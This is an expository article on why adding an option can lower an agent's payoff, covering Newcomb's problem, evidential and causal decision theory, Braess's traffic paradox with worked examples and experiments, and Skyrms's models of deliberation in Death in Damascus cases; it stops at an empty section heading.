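# When an Extra Option Lowers Your Payoff Because a Predictor Anticipates You

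## Predictors, expected value and why an extra option should do no harm

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring about. Her options are the things she can choose, and her menu is the full set of them. A longer menu can make a rational agent worse off, although economists have traditionally assumed that it cannot. Many of the counterexamples involve a predictor, meaning a person or process that forecasts the agent's choice (or the course of her deliberation) and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. If her way of reasoning favours the new option and the predictor foresees this, she can end up with less than the shorter menu would have given her. Philosophers disagree about whether such a loss counts against her way of reasoning or only against her situation.

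### The argument for longer menus

*Dworkin on Choice*, a set of Pomona College course notes on an essay by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, summarizes the ordinary argument that an extra option does no harm. Nobody has to take the option, so you are no worse off if you don't want it and better off if you do. Dworkin states this argument in order to reject it. *Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a version for ideally rational agents, in which someone who is doing X and is then offered a Y that she knows to be worse can go on doing X.

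The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose A is the best option on the old menu, with expected value U(A), and somebody adds B. An agent who chooses well now gets the larger of U(A) and U(B), which is never less than U(A).

This argument assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that considering B does not itself harm her. Neither assumption holds for real people. Yudkowsky points out that an agent with limited computing power uses some of it to evaluate the extra options, and that people seem to suffer from resisting a temptation even when they succeed. In these cases, extra options do harm because of the agent's limitations. The predictor cases are interesting because the harm arises without any such limitations. From here on, the agent makes no mistakes, and deliberating does her no harm.

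The other requirement, which is easier to miss, is that U(A) must stay the same when B is added. U(A) depends on the payoff from A in each situation the agent might be in, and on how probable each situation is. The argument assumes that adding B changes neither. If it changes either, the agent can still choose A, but A may be worth less than before, and the better of her two options may then be worth less than A was originally.

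The assumption can fail simply because another person knows your options. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman discusses Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. If someone pointed a gun at him, he would correctly judge that he should open it, and robbers can work this out too. His ability to open the safe therefore makes a robbery more likely, even though a night without one would be as good for him as before. Velleman adds that a cashier who opens the safe at gunpoint can consistently think that he is doing what is best and wish that he had never had the option.

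An extra option can change the payoffs as well as the probabilities. In Velleman's example, someone invited to dinner can no longer be absent by default and can stay away only by refusing.

One could defend the original argument by saying that nobody has added an option to an otherwise unchanged menu. A commenter on a 2013 rerun of *Harmful Options* made this point about agents who learn from each other's choices, noting that the offer of Y replaces plain X with X plus whatever an onlooker now knows. This seems right, and it identifies exactly which assumption fails. But the cashier is still worse off, because declining to open the safe does not restore the job as it was before the option was added.

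The robbers in this story respond to what the cashier can do, whereas a predictor responds to a forecast of what the agent will do. An agent facing a predictor must therefore decide whether to treat her own choice as evidence about payoffs that are already fixed, a problem the cashier never faces.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted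 she would one-box.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns are states. A state is a way the world may already be, which the present choice cannot affect.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists several background conditions that matter. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent has plenty of time and is free to change her mind. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Given her choice, nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of that accuracy. She cares only about the money from this one round and values every dollar equally.

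In Nozick's version, the agent has great confidence in the predictor but no exact figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set it at 90% so that they can calculate with it. This has to mean that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. An overall accuracy of 90% is not enough, because if 90% of people take both boxes, someone who always forecasts "both" would achieve it without any skill.

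### Two ways of working out expected value

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option with the highest value of

V(X) = Σ P(K | X) × pay(X, K)

Here X is an option and K is a state. P(K | X) is the agent's credence (the probability she assigns) that K is the case, on the supposition that she chooses X. The payoff of choosing X when K is the case is pay(X, K), and the sign Σ means that she adds up the products for all the states. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, glosses the result as how good you would expect things to be if you learned that you had chosen X. With a 90% predictor:

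V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends taking only one box, which has a much higher expected value. It would recommend the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) differs in a single term:

U(X) = Σ P(K) × pay(X, K)

P(K) is the agent's present credence in the state, without supposing that she chooses X. The reason for the change is that a choice can be a sign of something without causing it. Schmidtz and Wright illustrate this with an example of Nozick's. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One carried a heritable disease that goes along with an academic bent. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that becoming an athlete would make it less likely that he is the sick man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career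 on that basis, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. A causal decision theorist likewise holds that the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box.

There are several versions of CDT, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that they agree on cases like Newcomb's. To apply the formula we need the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one box. Call it p. Then:

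U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy affects the two totals but has no effect on the gap between them. If the agent's credence that she will take one box is q, then p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which gives these figures:

| Credence that she will take one box (q) | Credence that the predictor forecast one box (p) | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
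|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Both totals change as she makes up her mind, because her leaning is evidence about the forecast. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing comes out ahead in every row. In other cases the ranking reverses as she approaches a decision, and theorists then also test whether an option is ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the others once she supposes she has decided on it.

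### Strict dominance

A shorter argument for two-boxing uses no probabilities. One option strictly dominates another if it pays more in every state. Taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one, because in the first table it pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 in the left column and $1,000 rather than nothing in the right. CDT always ranks an option above any option it strictly dominates, because it gives each column the same weight for every option. EDT can reverse the order, because its column weights depend on the option.

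Dominance reasoning goes wrong if the columns of the decision table aren't really states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as already settled, when studying would make it more likely.

Schmidtz and Wright show that Newcomb's problem invites a similar mistake in the other direction. If we label the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking one box pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while taking both pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither choice dominates. But once the forecast has been made, the agent's choice makes it true or false. The columns should instead be the possible forecasts, because she cannot influence which one was made.

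### Who does better?

The main complaint against CDT is that its followers leave with less money. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that this is an odd case in which somebody has decided to reward irrationality. A one-boxer who finds $1,000,000 would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

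Gallow supports the causal side with a small-stakes example. If the predictor forecast L, box L holds $100 and box M holds $110. If the predictor forecast M, L is empty and M holds $10. The agent may take only one box. The forecasts are 90% reliable, so L has an evidential value of $90 and M has one of $20. Suppose she is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes. He begs her to take M, as he would whatever he saw. She follows EDT, so she refuses. She also refuses to let him tell her what is inside, because once she knew she would take M, and she currently regards that as the worse result. If the game's producers threatened to take $60 from Oliver unless she listened, she would let them, since $90 less $60 is still more than $20. Gallow does not think a rational agent would behave like this.

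The story is a problem for EDT, though not a decisive one. Olivers whose agents refuse to listen leave with $30 on average, and those whose agents listen leave with $20. One side in the debate compares people who choose differently and so tend to find different boxes, while the other compares what a single person could get from the boxes in front of her. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about which should guide a choice. Neal, who argues for two-boxing wherever the predictor works by realistic means, begins by conceding that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

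### Three questions to keep apart

An added option is harmful, in the sense that matters here, if its presence on the menu lowers the expected payoff of an agent who follows a given decision rule. The same option may therefore be harmful under one rule and harmless under another. Any such case raises three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them while believing that one has answered another:

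- Does adding the option lower the agent's expected payoff?
- Once the option is there, is it rational to take it?
- Would it have been rational to have it removed beforehand?

The cashier is worse off because he can open the safe. He should still open it when a robber pulls a gun, but he would have done well to ask his employer for a safe he couldn't open. He can be right to use the option even though having it makes him worse off.

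Decision theories disagree about the extra option in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky describes an agent who can at first take only the opaque box, and then somebody offers her both. He holds that an ideally rational agent should not regret the offer, and that if she does, the fault is in her way of thinking, which leaves her unable to avoid the worse choice. A causal decision theorist can accept that the offer costs her money if the predictor foresaw it, and still insist that taking both boxes is rational once their contents are fixed. An evidential decision theorist denies that taking both is rational.

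They disagree less about removing the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that CDT can endorse cultivating a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, even though it condemns one-boxing afterwards. Fixing one's later choice in advance, called binding, would serve the same purpose, for example by having somebody take the transparent box away. If the agent gives up that box before the forecast, and the predictor knows it, she can expect to find the million. But if she gives it up after the predictor has filled the boxes, she has thrown away $1,000 according to CDT.

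## Braess's road network, 1968: a new link that slows every driver

The best-known example of an extra option doing harm without a predictor comes from traffic planning. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess published a small road network in which adding a road makes every driver's journey take longer, although the old roads and the number of drivers stay the same. According to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020), he got the idea from a seminar in Münster in 1967, when he was 29.

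### One unit of traffic

In the simplest version, one unit of traffic represents so many drivers that no single driver has a noticeable effect. They all travel from the same start to the same finish and care only about their travel time, measured in hours. One route goes through town A and the other through town B. Each has a narrow link that slows as it fills and a wide link that always takes the same time.

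| Link | Cost |
|---|---|
| Start to A (narrow) | The share of traffic using it |
| A to finish (wide) | 1 |
| Start to B (wide) | 1 |
| B to finish (narrow) | The share of traffic using it |

If a share x of the drivers goes through A, the travel time is x + 1 on that route and 1 + (1 − x) on the route through B. The busier route is slower, so drivers leave it until half of them are on each. Both routes then take 1.5. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no driver would save time by switching alone.

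Now a planner opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. This creates a third route, from the start to A, across to B and on to the finish, which uses both narrow links and neither of the wide ones. While the traffic still splits evenly, the new route costs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so drivers begin to take it. But each driver who does so now adds to the traffic on two narrow links instead of one. If a share z has moved and the rest still split evenly, each narrow link carries (1 + z)/2 of the traffic, and so:

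cost of the new route = 1 + z

cost of an old route = (1 + z)/2 + 1

The new route is cheaper by (1 − z)/2, which stays above zero until every driver has moved.

| Share on the new route (z) | Cost of the new route | Cost of an old route | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once half the drivers have moved to the new route, their travel time is back to the original 1.5, and everyone else's is longer. Drivers keep moving because the old routes are now slower than the new one. They stop when everyone's travel time is 2. A driver who went back to an old route would gain nothing, because she would take one full narrow link and one wide link, each with a travel time of 1.

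Braess's own example has six vehicles and a new link that takes some time to cross. As Nagurney and Nagurney set it out, each vehicle has a travel time of 83 before the link opens. The new route would take 70 if nobody used it, which is short enough to attract drivers. In the new equilibrium, two vehicles take each of the three routes, and all six have a travel time of 92.

### Why nobody goes back

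Tittel's example in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* has 4,000 drivers. A narrow road takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and a wide road always takes 45 minutes. Without the new road, every driver needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and a driver who switched routes would need 65.01. With the new road, which again takes no time, every driver ends up taking 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85.

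In this version the new route strictly dominates the old ones. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while the wide road it replaces takes 45. A driver who takes the new road is not misjudging the traffic or reasoning badly, because she saves at least five minutes whatever the others do.

It is natural to say that the new option harms each driver, but we should be careful about whose option does the harm. Suppose that drivers need a permit for the new road. One driver's journey then depends on who has a permit:

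| | She has no permit | She has a permit |
|---|---|---|
| The others have no permits | 65 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| The others have permits | 85 minutes | 80 minutes |

Her own permit helps her in both rows, but she loses time because the others have permits too. The usual argument that an extra option can't hurt fails here because the old routes slow from 65 minutes to 85 as the other drivers crowd onto the narrow roads. Giving up her own permit would make her trip five minutes longer. All the drivers would do well to vote to close the road, even though each is right to use it while it is open.

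Braess's network differs from the single-agent cases, in which only one person gets the extra option. A one-person version needs something that makes the other payoffs vary with her choice, as a predictor does. In 1993 the philosopher A. D. Irvine argued that Newcomb's problem already has this structure.

Braess says on his home page that his result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox. He explains it by the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. For the average driver, the optimum is the division of traffic with the lowest total travel time, but no driver has an incentive to bring it about alone. In the one-unit network, the average travel time is 1.5 + z²/2, where z is the share of traffic on the new link. The optimum therefore leaves the link empty, but a driver could then shorten their own trip by 0.5 by using it.

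Tolls are an alternative to closing the link. For Braess's original network, Nagurney and Nagurney give tolls of 30 on each narrow link, 3 on each wide link and nothing on the new one. If the traffic splits evenly between the old routes, the total for each is 116, made up of 83 for travel and 33 in tolls. The new route would total 130, with 70 for travel and 60 in tolls, so self-interested drivers don't use the new link.

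### How large the loss can be

In the one-unit network, the average travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum, a ratio of 4/3. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can never be higher in any network with linear travel times. In such a network, each driver on a link carrying traffic f takes af + b to cross it, where neither a nor b is negative.

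The proof is short. For each link, let f be its traffic in equilibrium and x its traffic in the optimum. The total travel time over all links is E = Σ f(af + b) in equilibrium and O = Σ x(ax + b) in the optimum.

1. Freeze the cost of every link at its equilibrium level. At those costs every driver is already on a cheapest route, so rearranging the traffic into the optimal pattern cannot lower the total. Hence E ≤ Σ x(af + b).
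2. For each link, x(af + b) = x(ax + b) + ax(f − x). The product x(f − x) is largest when x is half of f, so it is at most f²/4. The last term is therefore at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of f(af + b).
3. Adding up over the links gives E ≤ O + E/4, and so E ≤ (4/3)O.

This also limits the harm that new roads can do. Drivers could always ignore a new link, so the best possible average travel time on the larger network is no longer than the old equilibrium average. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, new links can therefore raise the average by at most a third. The one-unit network reaches that limit. The increase is about 23% in Tittel's example (from 65 to 80) and about 11% in Braess's own (from 83 to 92). If travel times rise more steeply than linearly, the increase can be larger.

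Nagurney and Nagurney report a result by Pas and Principio (1997) that the new link in Braess's original network does harm only if demand is between 2.58 and 8.89 vehicles. We can check both limits. If demand is d and everyone takes the new route, each trip takes 10 + 21d, compared with 50 + 5.5d in the old network. When d is below 2.58, the new route is quicker than the old network, so the link helps. If all the traffic stays on the old routes, a trip on the empty new route would take 10 + 10d. When d is above 8.89, that is longer than a trip on the old routes, so nobody takes the new one.

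### Springs and queues

The biologist Joel Cohen and the physicist Paul Horowitz built the same structure out of springs and strings in 1991. In an idealised version, there are two springs whose length is proportional to the load they carry, and each is one metre long under the full weight. One spring hangs from the ceiling, a very short string ties the second below it, and the weight hangs from the second. Each spring carries the full weight, so the weight hangs two metres below the ceiling. A one-metre safety string runs from the ceiling to the top of the lower spring, and another runs from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Both are just long enough to reach, so they carry no load.

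If you cut the short string, the weight rises. It now hangs from two separate chains, each made of one spring and one safety string. Each spring carries half the weight and shrinks to half a metre, so the weight hangs 1.5 metres below the ceiling. The load corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, the springs to the narrow links, the safety strings to the wide ones, and the short string to the free link between the towns. Nagurney and Nagurney add that real safety strings may stretch, but the weight still rises as long as they stretch less than the springs shrink. The apparatus makes no decisions, so faulty deliberation cannot explain the effect.

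Cohen had published a queueing version with the mathematician Frank Kelly a year earlier. Its delays arise because customers arrive at random and wait for a server, whereas Braess assumed a travel time for each level of traffic. Suppose two customers enter per minute on average. Each of the two routes has one counter, which can serve 2.5 customers a minute, and one stage that takes two minutes on average however many people are there. In the standard model, a customer spends an average of 1/(2.5 − r) minutes waiting and being served at a counter that receives r customers a minute. With one customer a minute at each counter, that is 0.67 minutes, and the whole journey takes 2.67 minutes.

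A new shortcut leads from the first counter to the second, avoids both two-minute stages, and takes one minute on average. At the old level of crowding, a customer who took it would need 0.67 + 1 + 0.67 ≈ 2.33 minutes. Customers switch to it until each counter receives 1.5 people a minute and takes one minute to get through. All three routes then take three minutes. Customers choose by average times and cannot see the queues beforehand.

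### Laboratory drivers

These calculations describe the equilibrium, but people might never reach it, or might learn to avoid the new road once they see that it slows everyone. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested this in two experiments with networks of different layouts. Relatively large groups of participants, with money at stake, independently chose routes over repeated rounds in a network with or without the added links. With experience, participants in the network with the added links converged on the equilibrium routes instead of learning to avoid them, even though their earnings fell sharply as a result.

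Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a larger network, with four routes before the addition and six after. They also varied how much participants could learn about what the others had done. Choices again converged on the equilibrium.

*The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* (Mark, Seale and colleagues, 2017) reports that travel costs rose by 37% on average after the experimenters added a link, both when participants chose at the same time and when they chose one after another. This rise of more than a third doesn't contradict the 4/3 limit, because some costs in this network fall when more people share them. Participants therefore gained from staying together as well as from avoiding congestion. In nine of ten sessions they coordinated on the best equilibrium of the smaller network, and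 the added link then broke up that coordination. The 37% combines this failure with ordinary congestion, so it doesn't measure the loss in Braess's own network.

In a laboratory, the experimenter fixes the number of drivers and how travel time on each link depends on traffic. If journeys get slower after a link opens, extra traffic from elsewhere cannot be the reason.

### Closed roads

The evidence from real streets is not controlled in this way. New York's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Tittel recounts that people expected a horrible day for motorists, but traffic seemed to flow better than usual. According to Nagurney and Nagurney, the authorities in Stuttgart added a street to relieve the city centre, but congestion got worse, and traffic improved after they closed the street again. In Seoul, traffic improved in 1999 when one of the three main tunnels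 closed for maintenance. It improved again when the city's planners later demolished a major motorway.

The evidence doesn't establish that the New York and Stuttgart cases are real-life examples of the paradox, although the Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox* presents them that way. The paradox requires that the same number of people make the same journeys before and after the road change, and nobody held that number fixed. On Earth Day, people who expected a traffic jam may have left their cars at home. A city can also change its traffic lights or bus services when it closes a road. Newspapers report uneventful closures because they are surprising, so we hear less about the closures that caused the expected jam. Nagurney and Nagurney themselves acknowledge that it is hard to control demand and measure travel times on real roads.

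The closures show that removing a road need not make traffic worse, but we can't tell from them whether the cause was the effect Braess described or some drivers staying away.

Models of real cities avoid the problem of changing demand, but they rely on assumptions about how drivers choose routes. Nagurney and Nagurney cite Fisk and Pallottino (1981), who found places in a model of Winnipeg's road network where the paradox could occur. They also cite Steinberg and Zangwill (1983), who concluded from a mathematical analysis of general networks that a new route is about as likely to produce the paradox as not. That estimate depends on the assumption that travel time rises linearly with traffic, and on some others, so it doesn't show that half of all new roads are harmful.

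### Simulated drivers

In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual cars. Each road is a row of cells, and a car can move forward only if the next cell is free, so jams form and spread, which Braess's formulas leave out. The simulated drivers chose their routes using either their own past journeys or information like that in a navigation app. Both kinds of information brought the traffic to its equilibrium, even when the new road made that equilibrium slower. Good traffic information therefore doesn't remove the paradox, and may even help drivers reach the slower equilibrium. The new road shortened journeys when there were few cars. At high densities, the traffic either locked up or fluctuated too much to settle into an equilibrium.

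Software agents that learn by trial and error can do somewhat better than equilibrium. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) placed 100 of them in the one-unit network with the free link. Each agent estimates the travel time of every route. It normally takes the route with the lowest estimate, but 1% of the time it picks one at random. After each journey, it moves its estimate for that route part of the way towards the time the journey took. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting 40 times.

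The traffic often kept jumping from the equilibrium towards the optimum and drifting back as agents returned to the new link. These cycles happen because the agents' estimates for routes they aren't using go out of date. The average cost over the cycles was below the equilibrium cost of 2, especially when all the agents learned quickly, moving their estimates 60 to 80% of the way to each new observation. When the agents also received prompt information about routes they hadn't taken, the cycles weakened or disappeared, and most of the cost reduction was lost.

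But this improvement is fragile if each agent has a different designer. When all the others move their estimates 60% of the way, a designer who wants the shortest journeys for her own agent should have it move only about 1% of the way. Carissimo and colleagues found no single setting that every designer would want to keep, and they conclude that selfish designers would achieve little or no improvement on the equilibrium. Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence that no such setting exists, because they mainly tested one deviating agent against a population that shared a setting, and did not let a hundred designers adjust to one another until nobody wanted to change.

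*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which some drivers weigh up costs and the rest take whichever route is most popular. The model multiplies the cost of the narrow links by a congestion factor between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the one-unit network. If more than two thirds of drivers weigh up costs, the new link does harm whenever the factor is above 2/3.

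With more followers there are several equilibria, and the result depends on which route the followers take. Suppose the factor is 0.8 and only 10% of drivers compare travel times, while the rest are followers. Without the new link, the followers all take one route and the other drivers take the second, which gives an average travel time of 1.656. With the link, the drivers who compare times all use it, because it is faster for them whatever the followers do. The average falls to 1.6 if the followers use the link too, but rises to 1.708 if they stay on an old route. The link can help here only because drivers were so unevenly split between the two old routes without it.

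Even this possible benefit requires the drivers who weigh up costs to make up less than about 15% of the traffic at a factor of 0.8, and less than about 6% at 0.9, according to the formula that Vyas and colleagues derive. Somebody must also be able to steer the crowd onto the new link. The model is purely mathematical, and Vyas and colleagues did not measure how many real drivers follow the crowd this way.

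## Models of deliberation, 1978 to 1990: choices that change their own evidence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's leaning towards one option changes what both options are worth, but not which is better. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a case in which the leaning also changes which option is better. They adapted an old story that Somerset Maugham had retold in a 1933 play. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo.

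### Death in Damascus

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes the decision problem that Gibbard and Harper made out of this. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from reliable predictions. The man dies if the book names the city he is in tomorrow, and otherwise he lives. He knows how the book works but not what it says. If we count survival as 1 and death as 0, the payoffs are:

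| | The book says Damascus | The book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the expected value of an option is his chance of surviving. Suppose the predictions are 90% reliable for either city, and let d be his inclination to stay in Damascus, meaning his current probability that he will stay. His credence that the book lists Damascus is 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d).

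| Inclination to stay (d) | Credence that the book says Damascus | U(stay) | U(go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Say he begins with a 40% inclination to stay in Damascus. Staying looks better, so he leans towards it. By the time his inclination has reached 70%, he thinks Death is more likely than not to be in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better. He starts leaning towards Aleppo, which is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and soon Damascus looks better again. The prediction in the book was made weeks ago and doesn't change, but he gets new evidence about it as he learns about his own inclinations.

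### Ratifiable options

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable option in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He hoped it would bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory in cases like Newcomb's. His definition was informal, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made it precise. Write U(Y | X) for the causal expected value of option Y, calculated with the credences the agent would have if she supposed that she was going to choose X:

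U(Y | X) = Σ P(K | X) × pay(Y, K)

X is ratifiable if U(X | X) is at least as high as U(Y | X) for every option Y on the menu.

The top and bottom rows of the last table show the results of this test for the two cities. If the man supposes that he will stay, staying gives him a 10% chance of survival and going gives him 90%. If he supposes that he will go, the figures are reversed. So neither city is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes the test and taking one box fails, because taking both yields more money whatever was predicted.

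A rule of choosing only ratifiable options would leave the man with nothing to choose. A coin whose fall Death couldn't foresee would solve this. Once he had decided to toss it, he could expect no better than a 50% chance of survival from any option, so tossing would be ratifiable. Skyrms warns against relying on this. Randomising may itself lower the agent's payoff, the predictor may foresee that she will randomise and punish her for it, or he may foresee how the coin will land. The philosopher Arif Ahmed later asked what such a coin should be worth to a causal decision theorist. The discussion from here on assumes there is no coin.

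### Skyrms's model of deliberation

In a paper of 1982 and then in a book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms treated this wavering as a process that one can calculate. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, describes the model, which works like this:

1. Start with an inclination towards each option. The inclinations add up to 1.
2. Treat them as credences about what you will do, and work out from them how probable each state is.
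3. Use those probabilities to compute the causal expected value of each option.
4. Average these values, giving each option a weight equal to your inclination towards it.
5. Shift your inclinations towards the options that beat the average, and go back to step 2.

Skyrms puts two conditions on the shift in step 5. It may raise the inclination towards an option only if that option beats the average, and it must raise the total inclination towards all above-average options. He says a rule that meets both conditions "seeks the good". A deliberational equilibrium is a set of inclinations that further rounds would leave unchanged. As Harper reports, Skyrms proved that if the probabilities of the states vary continuously with the inclinations, some set of inclinations is an equilibrium for every rule that seeks the good.

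Some philosophers reject step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that someone who is still deliberating has no credences about what she will choose. One reason is that we usually measure credences by bets, and a bet on your own choice gives you a reason to choose differently. James Joyce replied that this is only a problem with the measurement. His reply seems good enough for our purposes, since the man in Damascus can surely notice that he is leaning towards Aleppo. It is less clear whether he can put an exact number on that leaning, as the model requires.

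Skyrms used two rules for step 5. He took one of them from a construction with which the mathematician John Nash had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. Wolfgang Schwarz built an online simulator of the model and, signing himself wo (2008), in *Deliberation Dynamics*, gives Nash's rule as follows:

new P(X) = (k × P(X) + Cov(X)) / (k + Σ Cov(Y))

- P(X) is the agent's present inclination towards option X, and new P(X) is her inclination after the step.
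- Cov(X), the "covetability" of X, is the amount by which U(X) exceeds the average from step 4. If U(X) doesn't exceed the average, Cov(X) is zero.
- Σ Cov(Y) is the sum of the covetabilities of all the options. Dividing by k plus this sum keeps the inclinations adding up to 1.
- k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The higher it is, the smaller each step.

### A run with unequal payoffs

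Skyrms has a case called the Mean Demon, which is Death in Damascus with unequal payoffs and a predictor who is never wrong. In terms of the story, suppose that dying in Aleppo, among strangers, would be twice as bad as dying at home:

| | Death expects him in Damascus | Death expects him in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −50 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Since the predictor is never wrong, the man's credence that Death expects him in Damascus equals d, his inclination to stay. So U(stay) = −50d and U(go) = −100(1 − d).

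Start at d = 0.5 with k = 20. Staying is worth −25 and going −50, so the average is −37.5. Staying beats the average by 12.5, and going doesn't beat it at all. The new inclination to stay is (20 × 0.5 + 12.5)/(20 + 12.5) = 22.5/32.5, or about 0.692. Further steps give:

| Step | Inclination to stay (d) | U(stay) | U(go) | Average | He now leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −25.0 | −50.0 | −37.5 | Damascus |
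| 1 | 0.692 | −34.6 | −30.8 | −33.4 | Aleppo |
| 2 | 0.611 | −30.5 | −38.9 | −33.8 | Damascus |
| 3 | 0.665 | −33.3 | −33.5 | −33.3 | Damascus |
| 4 | 0.666 | −33.3 | −33.4 | −33.3 | Damascus, very slightly |

The process settles at d = 2/3, where both options are worth −33.3 and he has no reason to prefer either. He is still more inclined to go to Damascus, because the two cities look equally bad only if he thinks Death is twice as likely to be in Damascus, and with this predictor he can think so only if he is twice as inclined to go there himself.

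The pace of deliberation matters. With k = 100, the inclination to stay rises slowly, reaching 0.62 in four steps. With k = 1, it jumps to 0.96, drops to 0.02, jumps to 0.99, and keeps swinging indefinitely without reaching the equilibrium, which is still at 2/3. Armendt notes that such swings come from deliberating in separate steps. An agent whose inclinations change continuously would approach the equilibrium without overshooting.

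### Inclinations of zero

Skyrms's other rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how the more successful types in a population become more common. Harper calls it the Darwin dynamic, and it is also known as the replicator rule:

new P(X) = P(X) × U(X) / average

The rule doesn't work with negative values, so we add 100 to every payoff in the last example. The inclination to stay then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.636 and 0.652, and approaches the same equilibrium of 2/3.

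The two rules differ when an option has an inclination of zero. The replicator rule multiplies the current inclination, so an inclination of zero stays at zero, however good the option looks. Suppose the road to Aleppo has been closed and the man is resigned to staying, but then the road opens. He is sure that Death expects him in Damascus, so staying is worth −50 and going is worth 0. Under Nash's rule with k = 20, his inclination to go jumps from 0 to 50/70, or 0.71, while under the replicator rule it stays at 0.

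Skyrms thought the replicator rule fitted better with ordinary belief revision, because evidence never raises a credence that is exactly zero. That is a good reason when the agent has ruled an option out, but a poor one when the option has just been added, because the zero then comes from the old menu rather than from anything she knows about herself. The rule also fails to "seek the good" in this case, since the total inclination towards the better options doesn't rise. To model an added option with the replicator rule, the modeller has to assign it a small initial inclination, which matters for Irvine's comparison of Newcomb's problem with Braess's network.

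### Where deliberation starts

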